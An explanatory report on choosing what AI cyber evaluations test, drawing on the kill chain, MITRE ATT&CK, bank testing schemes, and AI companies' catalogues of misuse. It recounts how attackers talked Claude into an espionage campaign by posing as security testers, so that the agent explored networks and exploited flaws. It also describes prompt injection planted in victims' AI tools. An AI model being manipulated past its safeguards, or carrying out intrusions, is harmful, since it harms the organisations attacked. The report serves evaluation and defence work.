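# Using records of real AI-enabled attacks to decide what cyber evaluations should test

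## Why cyber evaluations need a model of real attacks

A cyber evaluation tests how far an AI system could help someone carry out a computer attack. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also run them. Both want to measure the attacker's *uplift*, the increase in success, speed, scale or reach that comes from using AI compared with working without it. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes two kinds of uplift. AI may give people skills they lacked, so that more of them can mount a sophisticated attack, or it may let people who already have the skills attack faster and more often. The paper also lists new threats that could come from AI systems acting largely on their own.

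Evaluators can't test every attack, so they have to choose some to represent the rest. One way to choose is to use records of what attackers have done.

### The main forms of test

The easiest kind of cyber evaluation to run is a set of knowledge questions, often multiple choice, about attack methods and security tools. A computer can mark thousands of answers, but it is hard to write questions that the model has not memorised and that still resemble an attacker's work.

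Capture-the-flag puzzles, or CTFs, are the most common form of cyber evaluation. The evaluator hides a short piece of text, the flag, inside a deliberately weakened program or server, and the model has to find it. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. But the puzzles are artificial. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that a puzzle often has a single target, while a real company has a complex network.

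In an uplift study, people attempt attack tasks with and without an AI system, and researchers compare how well they do. This comes closest to measuring uplift directly, but it requires a lot of participants' time. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a person or an AI system attempts a multi-step attack, so the attacker has to decide where to go next as well as solve the problem at each step. Some researchers also forecast how a model might change the cost or frequency of attacks.

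### What a puzzle score leaves open

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that when a model does very well on reverse-engineering puzzles, a defender such as a hospital or a bank cannot tell directly from the score what to do. Reverse engineering means working out what a finished program does without its source code, and attackers use it, among other things, to look for flaws. The score does not show whether the defender should buy technology that makes programs harder to take apart, or rewrite its plan for responding to a breach.

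Interpreting a reverse-engineering score requires information about attacks. A thief who talks a helpdesk into resetting a password never reverse engineers anything, so better reverse engineering wouldn't help him. A group that depends on previously unknown software flaws (zero-days) may spend months of expert labour looking for one, and the same skill could save it a lot of money. The DeepMind team's list of recorded AI misuse also includes attempts to reverse engineer the security software that detects intruders. The same score therefore has at least three different meanings, depending on which attack the evaluator has in mind and whether the attacker was short of that skill to begin with.

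The opposite error is to leave out steps that matter. In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) judged that existing evaluations often overlooked evasion (hiding from defenders) and persistence (keeping access over time), though they thought these were among the areas where AI could help attackers most. Evaluators who use whatever puzzles are available will tend to test the skills that interested the puzzle designers.

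### Threat models and the kill chain

A threat model states who might attack whom, by what steps and with what harm. The evaluator then builds a test to represent it. The Bank of England's *An Introduction to Cyber Threat Modelling* similarly describes a threat by the attacker's goals, capabilities and way of working, so that testers can write realistic scenarios. A brief threat model might be "A small criminal gang steals the customer records of a regional furniture retailer by emailing its staff, then sells them", although the steps still need filling in. "AI could help hackers" is too vague to count as a threat model.

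The standard way to lay out the steps of an attack is the kill chain. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the defence company Lockheed Martin, adapted it from American military targeting doctrine. The military steps were find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and they were called a chain because a failure at any step stops the whole process. The version for computer intrusions has seven stages, shown below using the example of the furniture retailer that loses its records.

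1. *Reconnaissance.* The gang reads the retailer's website and its employees' public profiles, and settles on a clerk in the accounts department.
2. *Weaponization.* The gang prepares a false invoice that conceals a program for controlling a computer from afar.
3. *Delivery.* The invoice goes to the clerk by email.
4. *Exploitation.* The clerk opens it, and the hidden code runs.
5. *Installation.* The program lodges itself in the clerk's computer so that the gang can come back later.
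6. *Command and control.* The computer contacts a server that the gang runs, and from then on a person can operate it remotely.
7. *Actions on objectives.* The gang looks around the network, obtains an administrator's password, reaches the customer database and copies it out.

Each stage of an attack gives defenders a chance to intervene. For each stage, Hutchins and colleagues consider six things a defender might do: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive or destroy. At the exploitation stage, for instance, monitoring software on the computer can detect the attack, and a patch can deny it by removing the flaw. They also point out that an attacker who acquires a new zero-day but reuses old tools and servers at the other stages may gain nothing, because the defenders already know how to block the reused parts. By the same reasoning, an AI model that greatly improves one stage of an attack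 may not make the attack succeed.

The paper makes the stronger claim that a single mitigation breaks the chain. That seems right for a single attempt. But the paper also describes these adversaries as trying repeatedly and adjusting as they go. Its argument relies on each new attempt taking substantial effort, because the attacker has to replace whatever the defenders have learned to recognise. If AI makes those replacements easy, the defenders lose some of their advantage. An evaluator who cares about this has to test how easily a model can vary and repeat a step, as well as whether it can do the step once.

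### The same intrusion in ATT&CK

Seven stages are too coarse for building a test. MITRE ATT&CK, a public knowledge base that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, provides the finer description. In it a *tactic* is the attacker's immediate goal and a *technique* is the way of reaching it, with sub-techniques below that, as Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, explain. The theft at the furniture retailer might come out like this:

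| Kill-chain stage | ATT&CK tactic | Example of a technique |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | Gather Victim Identity Information |
| Weaponization | Resource Development | Develop Capabilities |
| Delivery | Initial Access | Phishing (sub-technique: Spearphishing Attachment) |
| Exploitation | Execution | User Execution |
| Installation | Persistence | Create or Modify System Process |
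| Command and control | Command and Control | Application Layer Protocol |
| Actions on objectives | Discovery, Credential Access, Lateral Movement, Collection, Exfiltration | Exfiltration Over C2 Channel |

The main difference is in the last row, where ATT&CK divides one kill chain stage into five tactics. Much of the work of a real intrusion happens in that stage. ATT&CK also imposes no fixed order, which matters because attackers skip steps, repeat them and change plan. If the gang had bought the clerk's password, it would not have needed the false invoice, and the entry would fall under the ATT&CK technique Valid Accounts. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), a review of 13 simulated attacks on financial firms, counted 469 successful tactics across them. It treats the kill chain as a useful guide to behaviour that is often non-linear in practice.

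The first public version of ATT&CK, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for ordinary company networks, and adds an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to the recorded campaigns. In April 2026 MITRE also split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, so anyone who compares an older coding of incidents with a newer one has to translate the tactic labels.

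Strom and colleagues warn defenders against trying to cover every technique in ATT&CK, which they call unrealistic, and the same warning applies to evaluators who might write a test for each one. Some techniques, such as looking up a computer's network settings, are things that legitimate users do all day, and most can be carried out in more ways than anyone could list in advance. A technique's presence in ATT&CK means that attackers have used it, but evaluators also need to know whether it is common, expensive or harmful to choose what to test.

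### Testing banks against likely attackers

Security teams had to choose what to test well before AI evaluators did. ATT&CK came out of exercises at MITRE in which one team imitated known attackers on a live part of the company's network and another tried to catch them. This is called *adversary emulation*. Testers use intelligence about specific attackers to copy how they operate, and check whether the defences detect them. Strom and colleagues distinguish it from red teaming, in which testers think like an attacker but don't follow any known one. Financial regulators use the terms more loosely, and their "red team" tests are largely emulation.

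The most developed examples are in banking, where British regulators have used a scheme called CBEST since 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes a "golden thread" that links each test to a threat against the firm and to the possible effect on the wider economy. The regulator first names the business services that matter, and the firm proposes the systems those services depend on. An independent intelligence company then spends about ten weeks studying who might attack the firm and how. A penetration-testing company takes roughly fourteen weeks to turn the resulting scenarios into a plan and carry it out against live systems, while only a small control group inside the firm knows about the test.

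The scenarios are fictional, but their motives, aims and methods come from real attacks, and they focus on what the Bank of England calls "probable rather than theoretically possible". They describe the stages of an attack using ATT&CK, the kill chain or a similar framework, and the testers must show how each step of their plan maps to a scenario. If a bank executive asks why the testers impersonated a supplier, the testers can trace that choice back to evidence.

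TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank first published in 2018, works in much the same way. European law now requires financial entities to undergo tests of this general kind at least every three years (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) explains that an ordinary penetration test is not enough because it finds technical weaknesses, often in one isolated system, without following a targeted attack through an organisation's people, processes and technology, which is nearly the same complaint made about CTF puzzles. Under TIBER-EU, the intelligence company must supply at least three end-to-end scenarios, including one that threatens the availability of a service, one that threatens the integrity of data and one that threatens its confidentiality.

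A test built only from past attacks would miss new ones, so TIBER-EU allows one of the three scenarios selected for a test to be a "scenario-X", which can use methods that nobody has yet seen but that the intelligence company expects. The limit of one looks more like a practical compromise than a calculated proportion. Under this rule, testers must state which part of the test rests on evidence and which on anticipation, and an AI evaluator could do the same.

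Other parts of the practice transfer less well. A bank test has one known defender, so the intelligence company can tailor everything to it. An AI developer has no particular victim in mind, so it needs a set of attacks that represents the threat to a wide range of victims. A bank test also imitates an attacker to measure the bank's defences, whereas a cyber evaluation sets up a target to measure a tool that an attacker might use. Finally, Flynn and colleagues note that nobody designed the established frameworks for attackers who use AI. An evaluation that faithfully copies last year's attacker, with last year's costs, misses the change that the evaluator wants to measure.

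### Other places to start

An evaluator can also build a threat model from sources other than attack records. Asking experts which attacks worry them is quick and can cover attacks that were never recorded, but the answer depends on who is asked. Another approach is to reason from first principles about what an attack requires. Part of the DeepMind argument takes this form: complex attacks have mostly been limited to well-resourced groups because the research, tools and persuasion require so many resources, so a technology that automates those things should let more attackers carry them out. A third approach starts from a capability threshold in a developer's safety framework, which is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards. The evaluator then works backwards to a test that would show whether the model has reached it. A threshold can define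 how much capability is too much without specifying which chain of steps to test, so in practice evaluators need to combine these approaches.

### The DeepMind framework in outline

The framework of Rodriguez and colleagues starts from records and has four stages. First, the team chose a representative set of attack chains, drawing on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and a large body of ordinary incident data. They selected seven archetypes, or general types of attack, based on how common and severe they are and how much AI might help. They call this set a "basket", by analogy with the basket of goods used to measure inflation. Second, they looked in each chain for bottlenecks, the steps that account for a large share of the attack's cost. Third, evaluators design tests for those steps, which should measure how far a model reduces the cost: how long the task takes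 compared with a person or a conventional tool, how often the model succeeds, how much expertise the user still needs, and whether the model can repeat the task against many targets. Fourth, evaluators run the tests and combine the results into what the paper calls a cost differential score. A higher score means more potential to make attacks cheaper and indicates the stages where defenders should act first.

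## The catalogues and what each one counts

Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind combined Google's records of attackers using its Gemini model with breach investigations by Mandiant (a security firm Google owns), a public list of major cyber incidents and advice from outside experts. The collections count different things, so the same number in two of them can represent quite different amounts of attacking.

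Suppose the gang that robbed the furniture retailer wrote its false invoice with a chatbot. It sent forty prompts from two accounts, tried the invoice on six retailers and got into three of them. An AI company might record forty prompts or two accounts. A threat-intelligence firm that noticed the shared invoice would record one campaign, meaning a set of related attacks by the same people. Breach investigators would record three intrusions if all three retailers called them in. An insurer might record one claim if only one retailer held a policy. Each count is correct, but reporting the forty prompts as forty AI-enabled attacks would greatly overstate the number of attacks.

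### What an AI company can see

An account record usually starts when a classifier flags a conversation or an investigator searches for a group that other evidence has already exposed. The investigator reviews what the account did and bans it if they decide it broke the company's rules. The company keeps the file and may later publish a summary or a statistic.

An AI company's own records are the most direct evidence that an attacker used AI, because they include the conversations. But they cover only the steps the attacker asked for help with. If an attacker copies malware from a chatbot to his own computer, the company normally can't tell whether he used it. The company sees more when the attacker runs the model as an *agent*, which carries out commands and reads the results, because the later steps of the attack then pass through its service too. Outsiders can almost never read the conversations.

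### Google's 12,000 instances

Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, catalogued the more than 12,000 instances that the DeepMind team analysed. The group had examined Gemini activity associated with known APTs ("advanced persistent threats", the industry's name for well-resourced attackers, usually backed by a state). It found APT groups from more than 20 countries using the model, though their victims may have been anywhere.

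Rodriguez and colleagues describe the 12,000 as attempts to use AI in cyberattacks in the abstract of their paper's first version, but as instances of "AI involvement in cyber incidents" in a later abstract. They still call them attempts in the body of the later version, and the number and source are the same, so they probably reworded the abstract without recounting.

The two descriptions aren't equivalent, though. An attacker's request for help can be listed as an attempt even if the model refuses, the answer is useless or the attacker loses interest. An incident has to have affected a victim, and to say that AI was involved, someone also has to show that the attacker used it for one of the steps. Twelve thousand attempts could come from a few hundred busy people, but twelve thousand incidents would be an enormous number. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), one of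 the largest annual collections, contains about 22,000 confirmed breaches of every kind.

The 30 examples in the DeepMind paper fit "attempts" much better. Some are plainly hostile, such as making a fraudulent business email more persuasive or automating the theft of data from a compromised mailbox. Others are requests an ordinary office worker might make, such as ideas for a publicity campaign or help with a character-encoding problem in a file-sharing program, and were included because of who was asking. Most of the examples look like single requests or small tasks, so an instance is probably close to a prompt, though the paper doesn't formally define the term or say how many accounts or groups are behind the total.

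Attempts are still useful for choosing tests because they show where attackers wanted help, which is a good reason to test whether a model can give it. But they can't show which of those steps led to harm. The DeepMind team also based its estimates of likelihood partly on how often attackers used each AI-assisted technique. Those frequencies describe known, mostly state-linked groups using one company's model, and a small ransomware gang might ask for other kinds of help. Outsiders have only the examples and some summary charts, so they can't recount the 12,000 or group them by campaign.

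### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published much more about how it made its count. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts than this during the year, but the study includes only those with enough detail to code in ATT&CK, so 832 is not an estimate of how many attackers use Claude.

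For each account, the team summarized what the person had done, extracted the tactics and techniques from the summary, and matched them to the version of ATT&CK then in use. This produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics in that version and 482 techniques and sub-techniques. An observation seems to be one technique noted once for one account, however often the person used it, because the observations average about 17 per account and the median account used 16 distinct techniques. Guru and colleagues at one point call the observations "actions", which makes them sound like separate hostile acts.

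Writing malware was the most common use, with 560 accounts (67.3 percent), and 64.7 percent of accounts had help disguising files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5 percent) used Claude for lateral movement, moving from one computer to another inside a network the attacker has already entered. Lateral movement makes up an even smaller share of observations, 0.7 percent. An evaluator estimating how many attackers seek this kind of help needs the 6.5 percent figure.

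The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding marks for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Risk formulas more often multiply such factors, but then a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead to keep cases such as working malware with no known victim. A medium score therefore doesn't mean that an attack succeeded.

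The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also point to a change in what people asked for, with requests for help with account discovery (finding valid user accounts inside a network) up 8.9 percent and requests for help with phishing down 8.6 percent. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary, takes this shift as a sign that attackers are applying AI deeper in their operations. That may be right, but these changes are small compared with the rise of 23 percentage points in the share of riskier accounts, and the median number of techniques was 16 in both halves. The published figures don't show how much of that rise came from changes in attackers' behavior and how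 much from better detection.

Ranking the accounts by number of techniques would not have singled out one of the highest-scoring cases in the set. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign, which it labelled GTG-1002, in which the attackers got Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to carry out much of the work with little human direction. The campaign scored the maximum of 100, although the attackers used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from those accounts because the attackers had built software around the model that let the model move from one stage of the attack to the next and make decisions on the way. ATT&CK had no entry for that.

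Anthropic publishes the totals in an interactive map on its website but doesn't publish the account summaries, so outsiders can't recode an account or check its risk score.

### Case reports from OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI mainly publishes case studies. It counts operations or networks, meaning sets of accounts that investigators think the same people control. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a total of more than 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted and reported since February 2024, but that total includes scams, influence campaigns and governments' efforts to control their populations as well as cyber activity.

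OpenAI's 2026 reports contain little about breaking into computers. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, lists scams, a case of "virtual targeting" and four covert influence operations. The *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several social networks. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026) describes the August case, another influence operation. OpenAI decides which cases to write up, so the small number of hacking cases doesn't mean that hackers have stopped using ChatGPT.

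The report of 8 October 2026 shows how odd an AI company's view of an operation can be. According to a blog's account of it, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI didn't see them creating campaign content. It learned about the operation largely from those internal reports, so it relied on what the operators chose to tell their superior.

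Microsoft's first disclosure of this kind, made jointly with OpenAI in February 2024, covered five state-linked groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Microsoft was already tracking the groups under its own names, and OpenAI closed their accounts. Since then Microsoft has mostly reported AI misuse as part of its wider threat intelligence, including its annual *Digital Defense Report*. The unit it counts is usually a named group or campaign. Because it sells both AI services and security software, Microsoft is unusually well placed, in principle, to connect a prompt with what later happened on a victim's computer. Readers see only its description of the case, so they have to take any connection it reports on trust.

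### Breach investigations and Verizon's AI findings

When a company discovers an intruder in its network, it calls in breach investigators, who reconstruct the attack from logs, malware and the affected computers. Their records can show details that an AI company usually can't see, such as how the intruder moved around, what they took and how long they needed. The DeepMind team used Mandiant's reconstructions and timelines for this reason when it looked for the resource-intensive steps in each attack. Mandiant's clients can buy access to its analyses, but the underlying case files are confidential.

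Investigators are much less able to notice AI use. A phishing email written by a chatbot looks like any other well-written email, and malware rarely contains evidence of who or what wrote it.

The telecoms company Verizon pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, police forces and insurance brokers. Its 2026 report covers more than 31,000 incidents, most of them between November 2024 and October 2025.

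More than 22,000 of the incidents in Verizon's dataset were breaches, in which someone confirmed that data had reached an unauthorised party. Verizon's team codes every case in a common scheme called VERIS, which records who acted, what they did, what they affected and what damage followed. A case normally needs at least seven coded details to count. The dataset excludes attacks that failed, attacks that nobody noticed, and attacks on private individuals that caused no loss to an organisation.

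The report's main findings about attackers' use of AI come from data supplied by Anthropic. Verizon's team requested the data because it doubted that victims could tell whether an attacker had used AI. Anthropic supplied 793 accounts covering eleven months, then added a twelfth month for its own study of 832 accounts. The two publications therefore rest on largely the same accounts, and citing them as independent confirmation of each other counts many of the same attackers twice.

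In the 793 accounts, the median attacker sought help with 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50. Fewer than 1 percent of the accounts were rated high or critical risk. If that held for the full year, nearly all the accounts in Anthropic's "medium or higher" group were medium. But Verizon describes the rating a little differently, in terms of detection hits, technical sophistication and the platform used, so the two scales may not match.

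Verizon then compared Anthropic's data with its own breach data. Of 837 observations of AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, 44 percent were phishing and 32 percent were exploitation of software flaws. In Verizon's data, the share of breaches that began with phishing has barely changed and is now 16 percent, while the share that began with exploitation rose from 20 to 31 percent in a year. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. That is possible, but a steady share isn't enough to show it, because phishing would keep the same share of a larger total if every type of attack became more common at once.

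The Verizon team also checked whether attackers were using AI for unusual techniques. For each technique in Anthropic's data, it counted the malicious programs and tools that ATT&CK lists as using that technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5 percent of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. So attackers were mostly getting help with things that existing tools already do. In October 2025, OpenAI had similarly described attackers adding AI to old methods to work faster. The Verizon team points out that its count can't include completely new techniques, because they have no ATT&CK entry.

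Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) claims that attackers are using AI to cut the time they need to exploit known flaws from months to hours. But the report's AI analysis concludes only that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale techniques that defenders already know how to detect. The press release also includes a useful warning that the data predate the latest AI models.

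### Public incident lists

Some attacks become public through journalists, officials or victims, and researchers collect these disclosures into public lists. Rodriguez and colleagues say they reviewed a database of "significant cyber events" from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, but their reference links to a University of Maryland database. The name they use resembles both CSIS's *Significant Cyber Incidents* and Maryland's *Cyber Events Database*. They describe a curated list of notable incidents, which fits CSIS better, so they probably used the CSIS list.

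The two lists support different conclusions. CSIS briefly describes attacks on governments, defence firms and technology companies, and economic crimes with losses above a million dollars. Because it includes only important attacks, its list is a reasonable source of severe cases but a poor guide to which attacks are common. The Maryland researchers code publicly reported events by attacker, motive, industry and effect. Counts by category are more meaningful in their list, although they still depend on what reached the press. Neither list usually gives every step of an intrusion, and an entry will mention AI only if the original report did.

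The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects harms and near-harms from AI systems of every kind, including car crashes and fake videos. People submit news reports, and editors group reports of the same event as one incident. The database is a good place to find AI-assisted frauds that made the news, but its entries rarely have the technical detail an evaluator would need to reconstruct an intrusion.

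### Technique databases

MITRE's analysts build ATT&CK from published reports of attacks. They link each technique to the groups, software and campaigns involved, and cite the original reports. But an entry doesn't show how common a technique is. Verizon's figure of 55 programs per technique measures how many tools exist, which is only a rough guide to how often people use them.

MITRE ATLAS has a similar layout but mainly covers attacks *on* AI systems, such as corrupting a model's training data or hiding instructions in text that the model will read. Its public case studies include researchers' demonstrations as well as real incidents. An evaluator could use ATLAS to design a test in which an AI system is the target, but it contains much less information about what AI adds to an attack on a hospital.

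### Insurance and loss data

An insurance record begins when a victim claims for a loss. The insurer needs to know what the attack cost and whether the policy covers it, so the file may list the costs of lawyers, lost business and rebuilt computers, and sometimes includes a forensic report. These records are good evidence of the harm an attack caused, but often contain little about the steps that led to it. Insurers publish totals and keep the claims files private, although some of their information reaches Verizon through brokers and reinsurers (companies that insure the insurers).

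IBM's annual study of breach costs counts breached organisations. ASIS International's *Average Cost of a Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that the 2026 edition covers 602 organisations in 17 industries that were breached between March 2025 and February 2026. Each breach compromised between 2,590 and 115,380 records. A theft of fifty million customer records would fall far outside that range, so the six-million-dollar average is little use for estimating the worst cases. The average also measures something different from the median ransom of $139,875 in Verizon's dataset. A ransom is one of a victim's costs, and 69 percent of the ransomware victims in that dataset didn't pay one.

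### The counts side by side

| Keeper | Unit counted | Period | Size | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, in Rodriguez and colleagues | "Instance", probably close to a prompt | Not stated | Over 12,000 | 30 examples and summary charts |
| Anthropic, in Guru and colleagues | Account, and technique within an account | March 2025 to March 2026 | 832 accounts, 13,873 observations | Interactive totals |
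| OpenAI | Network of accounts | February 2024 to October 2025 | Over 40 networks | Selected case studies |
| Microsoft | Named group or campaign | From February 2024 | Five groups in the first disclosure | Selected case descriptions |
| Mandiant | Intrusion | Ongoing | Not stated in the DeepMind paper | Analyses for paying clients |
| Verizon | Incident or breach at an organisation | November 2024 to October 2025 | Over 31,000 incidents, over 22,000 of them breaches | Totals and the coding scheme |
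| CSIS | Significant incident | From 2006 | Selected cases | The whole list |
| AI Incident Database | Harm or near-harm involving AI | Ongoing | Incidents of all kinds, few of them intrusions | All published entries |
| MITRE ATT&CK | Technique | From 2015 | 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques | The whole database |
| MITRE ATLAS | Technique against AI systems | Ongoing | Techniques and case studies | The whole database |
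| IBM, in ASIS International | Breached organisation | March 2025 to February 2026 | 602 organisations | Published averages |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would not give the number of AI-enabled attacks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different points in their work. One gang could therefore appear as three separate attackers in Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's records, with each company seeing only part of the attack. The same attack could also appear in Verizon's data as a breach with no sign of AI.

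Occasionally, an AI company's records can be matched with those of security firms. OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts that had used ChatGPT for help with phishing and scripting. Their activity overlapped with that of groups the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were tracking. In at least one case, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Such a match lets an evaluator trace an attack from the request for help to the message in the victim's inbox.

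## Judging what a report proves about AI's part in an attack

Most records don't come with a second source like that, so the evaluator usually has only one published account, often from a company that sells AI models or security software. Before using it, the evaluator has to determine whether the attacker used AI at all, for which step, and whether the AI made any difference.

Evidence that AI took part in an attack is easy to mistake for evidence that it made a difference. If the gang that robbed the furniture retailer wrote its false invoice with a chatbot, the provider's copy of the conversation shows that AI took part and in which step. It doesn't show that AI mattered, because the gang may already have had a usable invoice from last year. To judge that, the evaluator needs some idea of what the gang would have done without the chatbot. It might have tried fewer retailers, taken longer,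 sent an invoice that the clerk would have deleted, or carried out the same theft.

### How much the AI did

The scale below runs from attacks in which an AI system did nothing to attacks in which it coordinated nearly everything. Most examples come from the security company CrowdStrike's press release (2026) for its annual threat report, and the last two come from Anthropic.

| Involvement | What the AI system does | Example |
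|---|---|---|
| Bait or brand name | Nothing; the attacker borrows the name of an AI product to fool people | Malicious AI servers that impersonate trusted services and intercept data |
| Text and images | Writes messages or creates false identities | The North Korean group Famous Chollima invents personas to get its people inside companies |
| Help with code | Writes or repairs programs that the attacker then runs | The criminal group Punk Spider uses AI-generated scripts to steal passwords and erase evidence |
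| Malware that calls a model | Answers requests from a malicious program while the program is running | LameHug, which the Russian group Fancy Bear used to find and collect documents |
| Agent carrying out steps | Runs commands and reads the results while a person directs the operation | The "vibe hacking" intrusions that Anthropic identified in June 2025 |
| Agent coordinating the attack | Chooses and assigns the next tasks, with people approving a few decisions | GTG-1002, as Anthropic describes it |

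An attack that uses AI only as bait is ordinary impersonation, not an AI-enabled attack. CrowdStrike reports a case that is harder to classify. At more than 90 organisations, attackers planted malicious prompts in the victims' own AI tools, which then generated commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. An AI system did carry out a step, but it was the victim's system. Evaluators should keep these records separate, because they are relevant to testing how well a model resists planted instructions rather than to testing uplift.

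A place further down the table doesn't mean AI mattered more. CrowdStrike's researchers found that LameHug, which looks far more advanced than a false persona, "did not demonstrate a meaningful increase in effectiveness or sophistication" over traditional malware, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike*. A batch of convincing fake job applicants may well be worth more to an attacker than LameHug.

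### How good the evidence is

A provider's logs are the strongest evidence for the steps in which the attacker asked the AI for help. A published summary of those logs deserves a slightly lower grade, because outsiders have to trust claims that an investigator with the logs may be certain of.

Recovered files and servers come next. If a malicious program contains prompts and instructions for contacting a model, anyone with a copy can confirm how it works. But the file doesn't prove that anyone used it in an attack. The security company ESET found a program it named PromptLock and correctly described what it did, but mistook it for the first AI-powered ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) in use by criminals. University researchers had built it as a prototype, as Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research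 Project* recounts.

PromptLock also ran an OpenAI model locally, without contacting OpenAI. If a criminal did the same, OpenAI would have no log of it, and a recovered file might be the only good evidence.

Style is much weaker evidence that a model was used, though it is a reason to look for something stronger. An investigator may conclude that a model wrote a script because the comments are tidy, but people write tidy scripts too, and an attacker can delete the comments.

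The attacker's own claim is the weakest of the four. Criminals who sell hacking tools want customers, and extortionists want to frighten victims, so both have reasons to exaggerate, though their claims may still be true.

Many public claims include none of these. A company says that a group uses AI but doesn't say how it knows. The company may have excellent private evidence, but outsiders can't assess that evidence and shouldn't trust the claim just because the company is well known.

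### GTG-1002

The espionage campaign GTG-1002 has the most AI involvement of the cases in the table and is backed by the best kind of evidence, but people still disputed what Anthropic had shown.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. They persuaded Claude to take part by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing defences. Claude then explored the targets' networks, found and exploited flaws, tried out stolen credentials, and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the move from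 exploring to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of what data to take.

The most widely repeated claim was that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic applies this figure to "tactical operations" in its full report, but to "the campaign", which is broader, in the accompanying blog post. Anthropic says it reached the figure by analysing the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but it doesn't say what it counted.

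One way to measure AI's share of an attack is by time. In one example in Anthropic's report, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and using a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes. People therefore accounted for between 1 and 14 percent of the working time in these examples, which only partly overlaps with the 10 to 20 percent of "total effort" that Anthropic gives for the campaign. The examples leave out the labour of building the attackers' software, and Anthropic doesn't say whether its overall estimate includes it. Measuring by tasks or time also counts a routine scan and the decision to break into a government agency in the same way.

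The speed of the requests is good evidence that the attack was automated, which is part of the claim. At the peak there were thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for anyone to have typed them one at a time. (The blog post first said "thousands of requests per second", a rate hundreds of times too high, and Anthropic corrected it a day later.) But the attackers also had their own automation, so speed alone doesn't show how much of the work Claude did. Anthropic describes Claude as an "orchestration system" that divided attacks into tasks for other instances of Claude, which would mean that Claude coordinated the attack. In the next paragraph it describes Claude as an "execution engine" inside a larger system that kept track of the attack and managed the move from phase to phase, which would mean that Claude carried out steps. The claim that Claude carried out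 steps seems well supported. Claude probably also did some of the coordination, along with the attackers' software and the human operators.

Critics mostly complained that Anthropic had published no *indicators of compromise*, the technical traces, such as the address of a malicious server or the fingerprint of a file, that other defenders can search for in their own systems. According to CyberScoop, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the techniques were all off-the-shelf, that existing tools could already detect them, and that the report contained no actionable intelligence. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* scored the report "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer, a security news site, asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

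Anthropic's Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, but hadn't wanted to give them to the public. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, shared some of the concern about transparency but credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks at all. Anthropic's later study of 832 banned accounts added a count of the campaign's techniques and tactics, which is more useful to an evaluator than to a defender searching logs.

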